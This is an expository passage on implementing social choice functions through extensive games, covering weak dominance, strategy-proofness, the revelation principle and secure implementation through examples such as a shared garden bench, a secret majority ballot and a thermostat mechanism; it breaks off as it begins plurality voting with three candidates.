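# Implementing social choice functions through extensive games: when truthful reporting is weakly dominant

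## Social choice functions, extensive games and weak dominance

A social choice function is a rule that selects one outcome for every combination of preferences that the members of a group might have. Examples are majority voting between two candidates and giving a painting to the bidder who values it most, with ties broken in some fixed way. Economists and political theorists use such rules to state what a group should decide, but the rules are hard to apply because only each person knows her own preferences. Someone has to ask her, and once she knows how her answer will affect the decision, she is playing a game.

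Ana and Ben rent two flats in one house and share the garden, a plain lawn. Their landlord offers to put in a bench, but only if both want it, and does not know what either wants. If their preferences were public, the landlord would simply act on them and there would be nothing to design, as Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) point out in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*. The bench comes from Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), who use tenants in this position in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* to introduce the problem of asking people about things only they know.

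The landlord controls the procedure, meaning who answers, in what order, and who overhears whom, but not what Ana and Ben like or say. A careful landlord would want a procedure in which an honest answer never leaves either neighbour worse off than a lie would, whatever the other does. Whether honesty is safe in this way depends partly on the rule for deciding about the bench. It can also depend on the procedure, because a rule that makes honesty safe in sealed letters may not make it safe when people answer aloud, one after another.

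### Outcomes, preferences and the rule

An *outcome* is anything the group could end up with, described in as much detail as its members care about. The garden has two outcomes, bench and lawn. In an auction, an outcome includes both who gets the object and what the bidders pay, because bidders care about both. A *preference* is one person's ranking of the outcomes, possibly with ties. A person's *domain* is the set of preferences the organiser treats as possible for that person. If neither tenant is ever indifferent, each domain contains two preferences, bench over lawn and lawn over bench.

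A *preference profile* lists one preference for each person. With two tenants and two possible preferences each, there are four profiles, and the landlord's rule assigns an outcome to every profile.

| Ana prefers | Ben prefers | The rule selects |
|---|---|---|
| bench | bench | bench |
| bench | lawn | lawn |
| lawn | bench | lawn |
| lawn | lawn | lawn |

Let X be the set of outcomes and Dᵢ the domain of person i. A social choice function f assigns one member of X to each profile (R₁, …, Rₙ), with each Rᵢ in Dᵢ. Since each of the four rows above could hold either outcome, there are 2⁴ = 16 social choice functions for this garden, including "always lawn" and "whatever Ana prefers". Three people who rank three outcomes without ties have six possible rankings each, which already makes 6³ = 216 profiles.

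Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, start with the broader notion of a choice rule, which may assign several acceptable outcomes to one profile. They call it a choice function only if it always assigns exactly one. Using a choice function avoids having to settle which of several acceptable outcomes the group gets.

Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) observe in *Implementation Theory* that an organiser's task gets easier as the domain, the set of possible preferences, shrinks. A smaller domain leaves fewer situations that a procedure has to handle correctly. An organiser who knows that people value money additively, or that their rankings follow the order of positions along a line, can do things that are impossible when people might have any ranking.

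### One small tree

Suppose the landlord asks Ana first and Ben second. Each says yes or no, and the bench goes in only on two yeses.

```
Ana -- yes --> Ben -- yes --> bench
                   -- no  --> lawn
    -- no  --> Ben -- yes --> lawn
                   -- no  --> lawn
```

This is a small *extensive game*, a game described as a tree of moves that specifies who moves when and what each player knows when moving. The tree has seven *histories*, which are the sequences of actions taken so far. They are the empty history, where the game starts, then (yes) and (no), and then (yes, yes), (yes, no), (no, yes) and (no, no). The last four are terminal because nobody moves after them, and each leads to an outcome. At each of the other three, the game specifies whose turn it is.

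The game must also specify what Ben knows when he answers. An *information set* is a group of histories that the person moving there cannot tell apart. In the open version, Ben hears Ana's answer and can tell the history (yes) from the history (no), so he has two information sets with one history each. In the closed version, he writes his answer in another room without hearing hers, so both histories are in one information set. The same actions must be available at every history in an information set. If Ben could say "maybe" only after a yes from Ana, he could infer her answer from the actions available to him.

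An information set records only what a person observes, and he may be able to infer more. Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 textbook has an example with the same structure, in which a second mover who does not see the first move may still infer it because he knows what people like the first mover usually do. His inference does not change the game tree.

A *strategy* is a complete plan: it names one action for each of a person's information sets. In the closed version Ben has two strategies, yes and no. In the open version he has four:

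- yes whatever Ana says
- no whatever Ana says
- repeat Ana's answer
- give the opposite of Ana's answer

A strategy specifies an action at every information set, so each additional set with two actions doubles the number of strategies. A person with two actions at each of k information sets therefore has 2ᵏ strategies. A third tenant who hears both earlier answers has four information sets, one for each possible pair of answers, and so has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, even though she gives only one answer. A sixth tenant in the same open procedure has 32 information sets and more than four billion strategies.

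"Complete" has to be taken literally. Suppose Ana can now withdraw the whole question at the start. If she lets it go ahead, Ben answers, and if he agrees, Ana must confirm or refuse. She has two information sets and hence four strategies. Two of them begin with withdrawal and differ only in what she would have done at the confirmation stage, which her withdrawal rules out, so they produce the same result whatever Ben does. Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a tree of this shape and count both plans as strategies, because some solution concepts, though not the ones used below, depend on whether a plan is sensible at points that it never reaches.

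### Game forms and games

The tree above lists moves, information and outcomes but no preferences, so it stays the same whether Ana loves benches or hates them. Such an object is a *game form*, which consists of the rules together with the outcome of every way of playing. A *game* is a game form plus a preference profile, which gives the actual preferences of each player. Glazer and Rubinstein (1996), in *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game*, describe an extensive game form by four things: the histories, the function that determines who moves, the information sets, and the outcome at each terminal history.

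The landlord can choose only the game form. Each of the four preference profiles turns that form into a different game, and the landlord never learns for certain which one the tenants are playing. A strategy lists actions at information sets, so the game form alone determines which strategies are available. Whether a strategy is dominant also depends on the tenants' preferences, so dominance is defined for a strategy in a particular game.

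The distinction between a game and a game form goes back to Gibbard (1973). In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, he described a game form as a game without utilities attached to its outcomes, and used it to prove that, outside trivial cases, no voting system without chance can rule out strategic voting. Six years later, Dasgupta and colleagues collected the results on how an organiser can implement a chosen rule through a game form, and classified the definitions of success that other writers had been using.

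### Weak dominance

Let g(s) be the outcome when people follow the strategies s = (s₁, …, sₙ), and let s₋ᵢ be the strategies of everyone except person i. A strategy sᵢ is *weakly dominant* for a person with preference Rᵢ if, for every alternative strategy tᵢ and every s₋ᵢ, she likes g(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) at least as much as g(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ). In the lecture slides *Allan Gibbard*, Vlek quotes Gibbard as saying that, whatever anyone else does, such a strategy "achieves his goals at least as well as would any alternative strategy".

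"Every s₋ᵢ" means every complete plan the other players could follow, including plans that react to earlier moves. Checking whether yes is weakly dominant for Ana in the open version therefore requires comparing her two answers against each of Ben's four strategies.

| Ben's plan | If Ana says yes | If Ana says no |
|---|---|---|
| always yes | bench | lawn |
| repeat Ana | bench | lawn |
| do the opposite | lawn | lawn |
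| always no | lawn | lawn |

If Ana prefers the bench, saying yes is better in the top two rows and no worse in the others, so it is weakly dominant. If she prefers the lawn, the same table shows that saying no is weakly dominant. Truth is weakly dominant here because a no guarantees her the lawn, while a yes can get her the bench and never gets her anything worse than the lawn. Many rules give later movers more room to react in harmful ways. Wang and Zheng (2025), in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling*, characterise when truth remains dominant as people gradually reveal their preferences and learn about one another.

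Many textbooks also require a weakly dominant strategy to do strictly better than each alternative in at least one case. The definition above omits this requirement, as do several writers. Glazer and Rubinstein let one strategy dominate another even if the two always lead to the same result. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) warn that a player's action in what they call a dominant strategy equilibrium need not dominate any other action in the stricter sense, since it may always tie with an alternative. In *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, Zhang (2026) calls a strategy dominant if it is optimal whatever the others do, and says that one strategy "improves" another if it is always at least as good and sometimes strictly better.

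Under the rule "always lawn", every answer Ana can give is weakly dominant in the loose sense and none is in the strict sense, though she loses nothing by being honest. The strict definition also causes a problem in game trees. Ana's two plans that begin with withdrawal give identical results, so neither can ever do strictly better than the other, and she would have no dominant strategy even in a game where withdrawing is always best. Under the loose definition, a person may have several dominant strategies, which matters for whether a game reliably produces the outcomes f specifies.

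### The contrast with Nash equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies, one for each person, in which nobody can do better by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. A weakly dominant strategy must do at least as well as any alternative against every combination of strategies the others could use, not only the one in the list.

Suppose both tenants prefer the bench and answer in separate rooms. If both say yes, they get the bench, and this is a Nash equilibrium. If both say no, they keep the lawn, and this is also a Nash equilibrium. When Ben says no, Ana gets the lawn whatever she says, so she has no reason to switch, and the same is true for Ben. Weak dominance excludes this second equilibrium because yes is weakly dominant for each tenant and no is not. When Ben says yes, Ana gets the bench if she says yes and the lawn if she says no.

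The same problem arises when the mechanism uses payments. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) consider a project that costs 2 and two people, Ana and Ben, who each value it at 1. Each names a number. If the numbers add up to at least 2, the project goes ahead and each person pays 2 minus the number the other named. This is the simplest member of a family known as Groves mechanisms. Naming one's true value is weakly dominant, and if both do so the project goes ahead. But both naming 0 is also a Nash equilibrium, because Ana could get the project only by naming at least 2, and she would then pay 2 for something worth 1 to her. The same is true of Ben. Naming 0 is still weakly dominated by naming 1. If Ben named 1.5, for example, Ana would gain 0.5 by naming 1 and nothing by naming 0.

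Nash equilibrium also requires people to know more. Each person must correctly predict what the others will do, and the usual justification, as Maskin and Sjostrom note, is that everyone knows everyone's preferences. They describe a procedure that shows how weak the resulting guarantee can be. Three or more people each report the whole preference profile, and the organiser ignores a single dissenter. No one person can then change the outcome, so it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to report the true profile, and also for everyone to report the same false one.

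Someone with a weakly dominant strategy can find it from her own preference and the rules alone. Dasgupta and colleagues list this among the attractions of procedures in which truth-telling is dominant. Such procedures require less information and computation, and the organiser need assume nothing about anyone's psychology beyond basic self-interest. But they also stress that in a great many economic settings no procedure of this kind leads to a satisfactory outcome.

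### What it means to implement f

An organiser who has chosen f wants a game form whose outcomes agree with it. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, a mechanism implements a rule if, in every possible state of the world, the set of equilibrium outcomes equals the set of outcomes the rule prescribes. Implementation in dominant strategies uses *dominant strategy equilibrium*, a list of strategies in which each person's strategy is weakly dominant for her. Since a function prescribes a single outcome, the definition requires that, for every profile in the domain, such an equilibrium exists and every such equilibrium leads to f of that profile. This is *full implementation*. The landlord's closed procedure meets this definition. Yes is the only weakly dominant answer for a tenant who prefers the bench, and no is the only one for a tenant who prefers the lawn, so the outcome agrees with the table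 in all four rows. The same procedure fails if one counts Nash equilibria instead, because both tenants answering no is a Nash equilibrium even when both prefer the bench.

*Truthful implementation* is a weaker requirement that applies to direct mechanisms, in which people report preferences and the organiser applies f to the reports. Reporting one's true preference must be weakly dominant for every person at every profile, so that the outcome is the one f chooses when everyone is truthful. A direct mechanism achieves this exactly when f is strategy-proof. People may also have other weakly dominant reports, and under this definition those reports can lead to a different outcome.

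To see the gap, suppose that tenants can be indifferent and that the landlord installs the bench unless somebody prefers the lawn. Each tenant reports "bench", "lawn" or "don't mind". Telling the truth is weakly dominant for every tenant, so the mechanism truthfully implements the rule. Now suppose Ana does not mind and Ben wants the bench. Every report is weakly dominant for Ana, because she likes all outcomes equally. If she reports "lawn", Ben does not get the bench that the rule selects, even though no one has played a dominated strategy.

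A different game form would not help. If Ana is indifferent, all her strategies are weakly dominant in any game. Full implementation would then require every one of them to lead to the bench when Ben prefers the bench and plays his dominant strategy. But one of them is the strategy Ana would use if she preferred the lawn, and in that case the rule prescribes the lawn. So the same pair of strategies would have to produce both outcomes, which is impossible in any game form.

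Indifference causes all of this. If everyone's preferences over outcomes are strict, any two weakly dominant strategies of one person lead to the same outcome against every combination of the others' strategies, since each is at least as good as the other and no one is indifferent between different outcomes. Replacing one dominant strategy with another, person by person, then never changes the result, and a social choice function is truthfully implementable in dominant strategies if and only if it is fully implementable. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) set this equivalence as an exercise. Strict preferences are a harder condition to meet than they sound. For example, a losing bidder in an auction usually does not care which of the others won, though it matters a good deal to them.

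In most of the literature on dominant strategies, researchers accept truthful implementation and worry little about the extra equilibria. Maskin and Sjostrom call multiple dominant strategies "typically much less worrisome" than multiple Nash equilibria. Researchers assume that a person who loses nothing by telling the truth will tell it, which Dasgupta and colleagues correctly present as a hypothesis about behaviour.

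Truthful implementation also matters because of the *revelation principle*, which Maskin and Sjostrom credit to Gibbard's 1973 paper. Suppose some game, however elaborate, implements f in dominant strategies. Each person then has a weakly dominant strategy for each preference she might hold, and it depends only on her own preference. Now suppose the organiser offers to play for everyone. Ana reports a preference, and the organiser plays the strategy that is dominant for someone with that preference. If she reports falsely, the organiser plays a strategy that does no better for her than the one she would get by telling the truth. So truthful reporting is weakly dominant in the new procedure, and the outcome is still the one f selects.

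The revelation principle can be used to rule out every game at once. Suppose a function always selects Ana's second choice among three outcomes. If she ranks them a, b, c and reports honestly, she gets b, but if she reports b, a, c, she gets a. Honest reporting is therefore not dominant in the direct mechanism, so no game implements this function in dominant strategies. The principle turns any successful game into a direct mechanism in which the organiser collects the reports privately, but it does not guarantee that honest reporting stays dominant if Ana and Ben make the same reports aloud.

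## A secret ballot as a one-shot extensive game

Three people choose between candidates A and B by majority vote. Each writes a name on a slip and drops it into a closed box, and nobody learns anything about the other slips until the count. Each voter strictly prefers one of the candidates, so there are 2³ = 8 preference profiles, and the social choice function f selects the candidate whom at least two voters prefer. Writing a name amounts to reporting a preference, so this ballot is the direct mechanism for f.

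An honest vote looks safe here, and it is. Showing why starts with the game tree, which fixes each voter's strategies.

### Two trees for one ballot

In the simplest tree, all three people vote at once. Many definitions of an extensive game, including the one Wang and Zheng adopt, allow several people to move at the same history. The tree then has an empty history, at which everybody votes, and eight terminal histories, one for each combination of votes.

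Real voters rarely act at the same time. In the other tree, they therefore move in a fixed order, say 1, 2, 3, and later voters do not see the earlier votes. The tree has 15 histories, of which eight are terminal, and one voter moves at each of the other seven.

| Voter | Histories at which she moves | Information sets | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty history | 1 | A, B |
| 2 | (A), (B) | 1 | A, B |
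| 3 | (A, A), (A, B), (B, A), (B, B) | 1 | A, B |

Voter 3 moves at four histories but cannot tell them apart, so her strategy is a single vote. Each voter therefore has exactly two strategies in both trees, one for each of her possible preferences, and each of the eight combinations of strategies leads to the candidate that f selects for the corresponding preferences. Weak dominance depends only on these strategies and their outcomes, so the two trees are equivalent for this purpose. Any other order of voters would give the same result.

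Wang and Zheng prove a general version of this. If a person learns nothing between two of her moves, the organiser can let her make the later choice at the earlier point without ever affecting whether truth is dominant. They call this step *coalescing*. They can also shift a hidden vote like voter 3's to the beginning of the game by treating everyone as having at least an empty move there. The step that can stop truth from being dominant is *illuminating*, which splits an information set so that someone learns more. If voter 3 could read the earlier slips, she would have sixteen strategies instead of two, like the third tenant who hears both earlier answers.

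Any social choice function f can be turned into an extensive game, the one-shot game for f. The n people move in some fixed order. Person i chooses a preference from her domain Dᵢ, and all the histories at which she might move form one information set. A terminal history is a list of n reports, and its outcome is whatever f assigns to that list. Troquard, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2011), in *Reasoning about Social Choice Functions*, similarly note that any social choice function can serve as a game form in which people's actions are the preferences they could claim to have.

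### Voter 1's four cases

Voters 2 and 3 can vote in four ways between them. The table gives the winner in each case.

| Voters 2 and 3 vote | Winner if voter 1 votes A | Winner if voter 1 votes B |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | A | A |
| A, B | A | B |
| B, A | A | B |
| B, B | B | B |

Suppose voter 1 prefers A. When the other two voters agree, her vote makes no difference. When they split, her vote decides the election, so voting A elects A. Voting A is therefore never worse for her than voting B and is sometimes better, which makes it weakly dominant. If she prefers B, the same four rows show that voting B is weakly dominant. Majority rule treats the voters alike, so the argument also applies to voters 2 and 3.

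The argument does not depend on what voters 2 and 3 want. They may vote honestly, misread the ballot, sell their votes, choose at random or agree on their votes beforehand. In each case voter 1 faces one of the four rows or a mixture of them, and since an honest vote is at least as good in every row, it is at least as good in any mixture.

### The equivalence

Write x Rᵢ y for "a person with preference Rᵢ likes x at least as much as y", and let D₋ᵢ be the set of all lists of possible preferences for the people other than i. A social choice function f is *strategy-proof* if

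f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) Rᵢ f(Qᵢ, R₋ᵢ)

for every person i, all preferences Rᵢ and Qᵢ in Dᵢ, and every list R₋ᵢ in D₋ᵢ. This is a condition on f alone and involves no game. The theorem that connects it to the game is this: *in the one-shot game for f, truthful reporting is weakly dominant for everyone at every preference profile if and only if f is strategy-proof.*

Suppose first that f is strategy-proof. Take a person i with true preference Rᵢ, and let the others use any strategies. Each of them has one information set, so each one's strategy is a single report, and together they submit some list Q₋ᵢ from D₋ᵢ. Every report in that list may be false, but strategy-proofness covers all lists in D₋ᵢ, so f(Rᵢ, Q₋ᵢ) Rᵢ f(Qᵢ, Q₋ᵢ) for every lie Qᵢ. Person i therefore does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying, whatever the others report, so truthful reporting is weakly dominant.

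Now suppose that f is not strategy-proof. Then there are a person i, preferences Rᵢ and Qᵢ, and a list R₋ᵢ of the others' preferences such that i strictly prefers f(Qᵢ, R₋ᵢ) to f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) when her true preference is Rᵢ. The others can submit R₋ᵢ, because every possible preference is an available report. If they do, she does better by reporting Qᵢ than Rᵢ, so truthful reporting is not weakly dominant for her.

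A hiring rule from Troquard and colleagues illustrates this second half. Two voters choose who fills a post that x now holds. If both rank the same candidate first, that candidate gets the post. Otherwise x stays. Voter 1 ranks y first, then x, then z. Voter 2 ranks z first, then y, then x. If both report honestly, x stays. If voter 1 is honest but voter 2 reports y first, y gets the post, which voter 2 prefers. The rule is therefore not strategy-proof, and honest reporting is not weakly dominant for voter 2 in its one-shot game.

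Both halves of the proof use the fact that the others' strategies are the same set as their possible reports. The "if" half requires that the others have no strategies beyond submitting a list from D₋ᵢ, and the "only if" half requires that they can submit any such list. When people can see earlier reports, they can still ignore them, so every list remains available, and Wang and Zheng show that truth can be dominant in a gradual mechanism only if f is strategy-proof. But a later voter who sees voter 1's slip can also plan to vote the opposite of voter 1. No fixed list of reports describes that plan, so the proof of the "if" half fails.

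### Private information and ex post equilibrium

Models of private information often define a strategy as a plan that names a report for each preference a person might have. The theorem is the same under this definition. The plans and actual preferences of voters 2 and 3 together determine one pair of votes, so voter 1 still faces one of the four rows in her table. Every row can arise, because a plan may name the same vote for both preferences. Checking dominance separately for each of voter 1's types therefore means checking the same inequalities as before.

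*Ex post equilibrium* requires truth to be each person's best reply at every preference profile, but only when the others are truthful. In the one-shot game, this is equivalent to truthful reporting being weakly dominant, provided that people have *private values*, meaning that each person's ranking of the outcomes depends only on her own type. As the true profile varies, the others' honest reports run through all of D₋ᵢ. The outcome and Voter 1's ranking of it are also the same whether a vote for B comes from someone who likes B or from someone who is lying.

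Without private values, truthful reporting can be an ex post equilibrium without being weakly dominant. Suppose two committee members each hold half of a file, and each half is marked 0 or 1. Both want to hire A if the marks match and B if they do not. The organiser asks each member to report their mark and hires accordingly. If one member reports honestly, the other gets the right candidate by also reporting honestly, so truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium. But if one member reports the wrong mark, the other gets the right candidate only by lying too, so truthful reporting is not weakly dominant.

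### Why every profile counts

The theorem covers every profile in the domain, though only one is the voters' actual profile. The hiring rule shows why checking a single profile is not enough. If both voters like x best, each can guarantee x by reporting truthfully, so honesty is weakly dominant for both. An organiser who checked only that profile would approve the rule and miss that voter 2 can gain from lying when his first choice is z.

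Like the landlord, the organiser does not know which profile is real, so she cannot check that profile alone. If she knew how likely each profile was, and the voters had the same probabilities in mind, she might only need truth to be a best reply on average. Without those probabilities, she needs a procedure that works whatever they are, and this leads back to dominance. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) give an argument for this in *Secure implementation*, which they take from Dasgupta and colleagues. A belief can put probability one on any single profile, so truth must be a best reply at every profile. Truth is then an ex post equilibrium, which in the one-shot game with private values is the same as dominance.

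### Duplicate reports

When truthful reporting is weakly dominant, other reports can be weakly dominant too. Under a constant rule, like "always lawn" for the garden, every report is. If f instead selects whichever of three candidates voter 1 ranks first, the reports A, B, C and A, C, B always produce the same winner. Such duplicates are harmless because either one leads to the outcome f prescribes.

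The harmful case is a lie that never matters to the liar but does matter to someone else. The tenant in the previous section who did not care about the bench could deprive her neighbour of it with such a lie. Saijo and colleagues show that the direct mechanism fully implements f in dominant strategies if and only if f is strategy-proof and *weakly non-bossy*. Weak non-bossiness rules out these lies. It requires that if replacing a true report with a lie changes the outcome for some combination of the others' reports, then the liar is not indifferent between the two reports for at least one combination, possibly a different one.

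Mizukami and Wakayama (2006), in *Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, found the same condition independently. They doubt the usual assumption that a person with several dominant reports will choose the honest one. All of those reports serve her equally well, and she may choose one out of spite because it hurts someone else.

### Adding a report that nobody uses

An organiser can sometimes remove a harmful duplicate by adding a message to the direct mechanism. The result is an *augmented revelation mechanism*, in which everyone can report any possible preference and some people also have extra messages. *Dominant Strategy Implementation in Pure Exchange Economies* (Mizukami and Wakayama, 2005) gives a small example with two traders and two goods.

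Trader 1 starts with the bundle (6, 4), six units of the first good and four of the second, and trader 2 starts with (4, 6). Trader 1's utility from a bundle (x, y) is either xy² or x²y, and trader 2's is either xy or (√x + √y)². The rule f has them swap bundles if trader 1 has utility xy² and trader 2 has utility xy. Otherwise, they keep their own bundles. A third outcome, which f never selects, is a "side deal" that gives trader 1 (7.5, 1.5) and trader 2 (2.5, 8.5). Trader 2 gets the following utility from each outcome.

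| Trader 2's utility function | No trade | Swap | Side deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 24 | 24 | 21.25 |
| (√x + √y)² | 19.8 | 19.8 | 20.2 |

Trader 2 is indifferent between trading and not trading whatever his type, so both of his reports are always dominant in the direct mechanism. If he has utility xy but reports the other type, trader 1 loses a swap that would have raised her utility from 96 to 144. Giving trader 1 a third message solves this problem.

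| Trader 1's message | Trader 2 reports xy | Trader 2 reports (√x + √y)² |
|---|---|---|
| reports xy² | swap | no trade |
| reports x²y | no trade | no trade |
| extra message | no trade | side deal |

The extra message never gives trader 1 a better outcome than her honest report. Against trader 2's second report, it gives her the side deal, which is worth 16.9 to her instead of 96, or 84.4 instead of 144, depending on her utility. But the message still affects trader 2's choice, because weak dominance compares his reports against everything trader 1 could do. Against the extra message, he chooses between no trade and the side deal. If his utility is xy, he strictly prefers no trade and must report xy to get it. If it is (√x + √y)², he strictly prefers the side deal and must report that utility. His honest report is now his only dominant one, and the outcome is always the one f prescribes.

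The trick needs an outcome that trader 2's two types rank differently. Mizukami and Wakayama's 2006 paper extends it to every strategy-proof f in a broad class of economic settings, which includes many exchange economies. Everyone submits either a preference or a pair of outcomes. If all submit preferences, the organiser applies f. If exactly one person submits a preference, she gets the outcome in the others' pairs that her reported preference ranks highest, or one she likes equally well. The others end up no better off than at an outcome that everyone ranks at the bottom. In all other cases, the result is that bottom outcome. Any two different preferences rank some pair of outcomes differently, so a lie is strictly worse than the truth against some messages, and truth becomes the only dominant strategy.

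For an organiser who can also use payments, Krumke and Thielen prove in *Strong Implementation of Social Choice Functions in Dominant Strategies* that if any mechanism fully implements f in dominant strategies, an augmented one does. They give a procedure that starts from the direct mechanism and eliminates the harmful duplicates one at a time. The number of steps is at most the square of the number of preference profiles, even though the number of bad equilibria can grow exponentially.

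Another problem is that a Nash equilibrium can have the wrong outcome even with extra messages. Suppose that trader 1 has utility xy² and trader 2 has utility xy, so that f prescribes a swap, but trader 2 reports (√x + √y)². If trader 1 is honest, no trade takes place. She cannot do better, because her other messages lead to no trade or to the side deal. Trader 2 is indifferent, so the two reports form a Nash equilibrium.

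### Everyone votes for the candidate nobody wants

The direct mechanism for majority rule has bad Nash equilibria even though majority rule has no duplicate reports. Suppose all three voters prefer B but vote for A. If one voter switches to B, A still wins by two votes to one, so no voter can gain by changing her vote alone.

With these preferences, five of the eight combinations of votes are Nash equilibria. B wins in four of them, where all three voters vote for B or exactly one votes for A. A wins in the fifth, where all three vote for A. The three combinations with two votes for A are not equilibria, since either of the A voters could switch and elect B. Unanimous votes for A and unanimous votes for B are Nash equilibria at every preference profile, because no single voter can change a unanimous result.

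Troquard and colleagues use a smaller case, with two voters and the rule "b only if both prefer b". This is the landlord's rule for the bench, and it has the same bad equilibrium. The direct mechanism therefore implements it only *truthfully* in Nash equilibrium, meaning that honest reports are an equilibrium at all four profiles but not always the only one. Giving voter 1 the whole decision removes the problem, since every equilibrium then selects her favourite. If the organiser instead always chooses the opposite of voter 1's report, every equilibrium is still correct, but voter 1 has to lie. A game form can therefore have either truthful or full implementation without the other.

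### Secure implementation

Saijo and colleagues say that a game form *securely implements* f if, at every preference profile, it has a dominant strategy equilibrium that leads to the outcome f prescribes, and every Nash equilibrium leads to that outcome too. They prove that such a game form exists if and only if f is strategy-proof and has what they call the *rectangular property*.

Let R be the profile of true preferences and Q a profile of reports. The rectangular property requires that f(Q) = f(R) whenever each person i, with true preference Rᵢ, is indifferent between f(Q) and f(Rᵢ, Q₋ᵢ), the outcome if she alone changed her report to the truth. With two people, the four profiles that combine R₁ or Q₁ with R₂ or Q₂ are the corners of a rectangle, hence the name.

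If f is strategy-proof, truth is always a best reply in the direct mechanism, so Q is a Nash equilibrium at R exactly when every person does as well with her report Qᵢ as she would with the truth, given the others' reports. The rectangular property then guarantees that each such equilibrium gives the outcome f(R).

Saijo and colleagues also show that an organiser who wants secure implementation need only consider direct mechanisms. Suppose that some game form securely implements f, and that people with true profile R play the strategies that would be dominant if their preferences were Q. The outcome is f(Q). If person i switched to her own dominant strategy, the outcome would be f(Rᵢ, Q₋ᵢ), and no other strategy would do better for her. If every person i is indifferent between these two outcomes, nobody gains by switching, so the original strategies form a Nash equilibrium at R. Secure implementation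 then requires f(Q) to equal f(R), which is the rectangular property.

Majority rule among three voters fails the test. Suppose all three prefer B but report A. If one of them switches to the truth, A still wins, so each is indifferent to switching. Yet f selects A for the reported profile and B for the true one, so no game form securely implements this rule.

With two candidates and strict preferences, constant rules and dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules for which no Nash equilibrium of the secret ballot elects the wrong candidate. Take a strategy-proof f that sometimes selects A and sometimes B. One voter's switch from A to B can never make B lose, since a voter who prefers B would then gain by reporting A. Find a smallest group of voters who can elect B when they alone vote for B. Suppose it has two or more members, who all prefer B, while everyone else prefers A. If everyone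 votes A, then A wins and no member can elect B alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though f selects B for these preferences. Hence some single voter can always elect B. By the same reasoning, some single voter can always elect A. These must be the same person, who is therefore a dictator, because otherwise the two could elect different candidates at once.

The two kinds of protection can be secured separately, but not in one game form. Honest voting is weakly dominant in the secret ballot. Majority rule among three voters also meets two conditions that Saijo and colleagues cite as sufficient for some game form to implement it in Nash equilibrium. First, it is *monotonic*, meaning that a winner who falls in nobody's ranking still wins. Second, a candidate whom all but one voter rank first always wins.

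Other well-known voting rules have the same difficulty. Suppose three voters each prefer a different one of three positions on a line. Each names a position, and any position with at least two votes wins. If there is none, the middle position wins. In a 2003 working paper, *Secure Implementation*, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato count five Nash equilibria besides the honest one. In three of them the middle position wins, as it should. In each of the other two, all three voters name the same end of the line, so that end wins. Their 2007 paper proves that when preferences have a single peak on a line and there are no payments, any securely implementable social choice function makes one voter a dictator over the outcomes it can select. A recent survey, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), also uses median rules to illustrate how much more secure implementation requires than strategy-proofness.

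Payments can make honesty the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ana and Ben share a thermostat. Ana's ideal temperature is 18 degrees and Ben's is 22, and each person's discomfort is the square of the distance between the temperature and their ideal. The organiser sets the temperature to the average of the two reports and charges each person the square of the distance between that average and the *other* person's report. If both are honest, the temperature is 20, and Ana's discomfort and payment total 4 + 4 = 8. If she reports 16, the temperature is 19 and her total is 1 + 9 = 10. If she reports 20, the temperature is 21 and her total is 9 + 1 = 10. Whatever Ben reports, her total is smallest when the temperature is the average of her true ideal and his report, which happens only if she reports 18. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so honesty is each person's only best reply and the only Nash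 equilibrium. Saijo and colleagues showed in 2003 that all mechanisms of this family are secure when preferences take this form. In their experiments, people chose dominant strategies more often in such a mechanism than in one with bad equilibria.

The organiser can also avoid bad equilibria by counting more outcomes as correct. Saijo and colleagues consider a "veto rule" for a project, under which not building is always acceptable and building is acceptable if nobody objects. The procedure is the same as the landlord's. If two neighbours both want the bench and both say no, they still get the lawn, but the lawn now counts as a correct outcome. However, the veto rule is not a social choice function, because it allows both outcomes when nobody objects.

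### Which bad equilibria to worry about

Secure implementation rules out every bad Nash equilibrium, including ones that people might never play. For example, three voters who all want B have little reason to vote A. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2019; revised November 2026) therefore rules out only the bad equilibria that fit a regularity in experimental data: people make mistakes, but they choose options with higher expected payoffs more often. An equilibrium fits only if such behaviour can come arbitrarily close to it.

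A dominant report always has the highest expected payoff, so in any such equilibrium people use it at least as often as if they picked reports at random. Velez and Brown consider two owners who swap houses only if both ask to, a game with the same structure as the two-voter rule. If both want to swap, each asks at least half the time. This makes asking strictly better for the other, so in equilibrium both always ask, which rules out the equilibrium without a swap.

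The secret ballot works in the same way. If all three voters prefer B, each votes B at least half the time. If two of them sometimes voted A, then for each of the two, the other voters would split with some probability, and voting A would then leave her worse off. So at most one voter can ever vote A, and B still wins.

Velez and Brown consider every common prior, meaning every probability distribution over profiles that the participants share. They show that the direct mechanism gives the outcomes of f in all the equilibria they keep, for every such prior, if and only if f is strategy-proof and non-bossy. A rule is *non-bossy* if a change of report that leaves the reporter equally well off leaves everyone else equally well off. Velez and Brown use a slightly stronger version in which the outcome itself must not change. Majority rule between two candidates meets this condition when preferences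 are strict, because any change of winner matters to every voter. If the voters also regard every profile as possible, strategy-proofness and weak non-bossiness are enough. The argument assumes that behaviour is close to equilibrium, which Velez and Brown think suits experienced participants, so it gives less reason to expect these outcomes when people vote under an unfamiliar rule for the first time.

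## Elections with three or more candidates and free rankings

With two candidates and majority rule, a voter never does worse by voting honestly. Suppose three voters choose among candidates a, b and c, and each voter may have any strict ranking of them. They use plurality rule, under which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Ties go to the tied candidate who comes first in the alphabet. Voter 1 ranks the candidates a-b-c (a first, then b, then c), voter 2 ranks them b-a-c, and voter 3 ranks them c-b-a.

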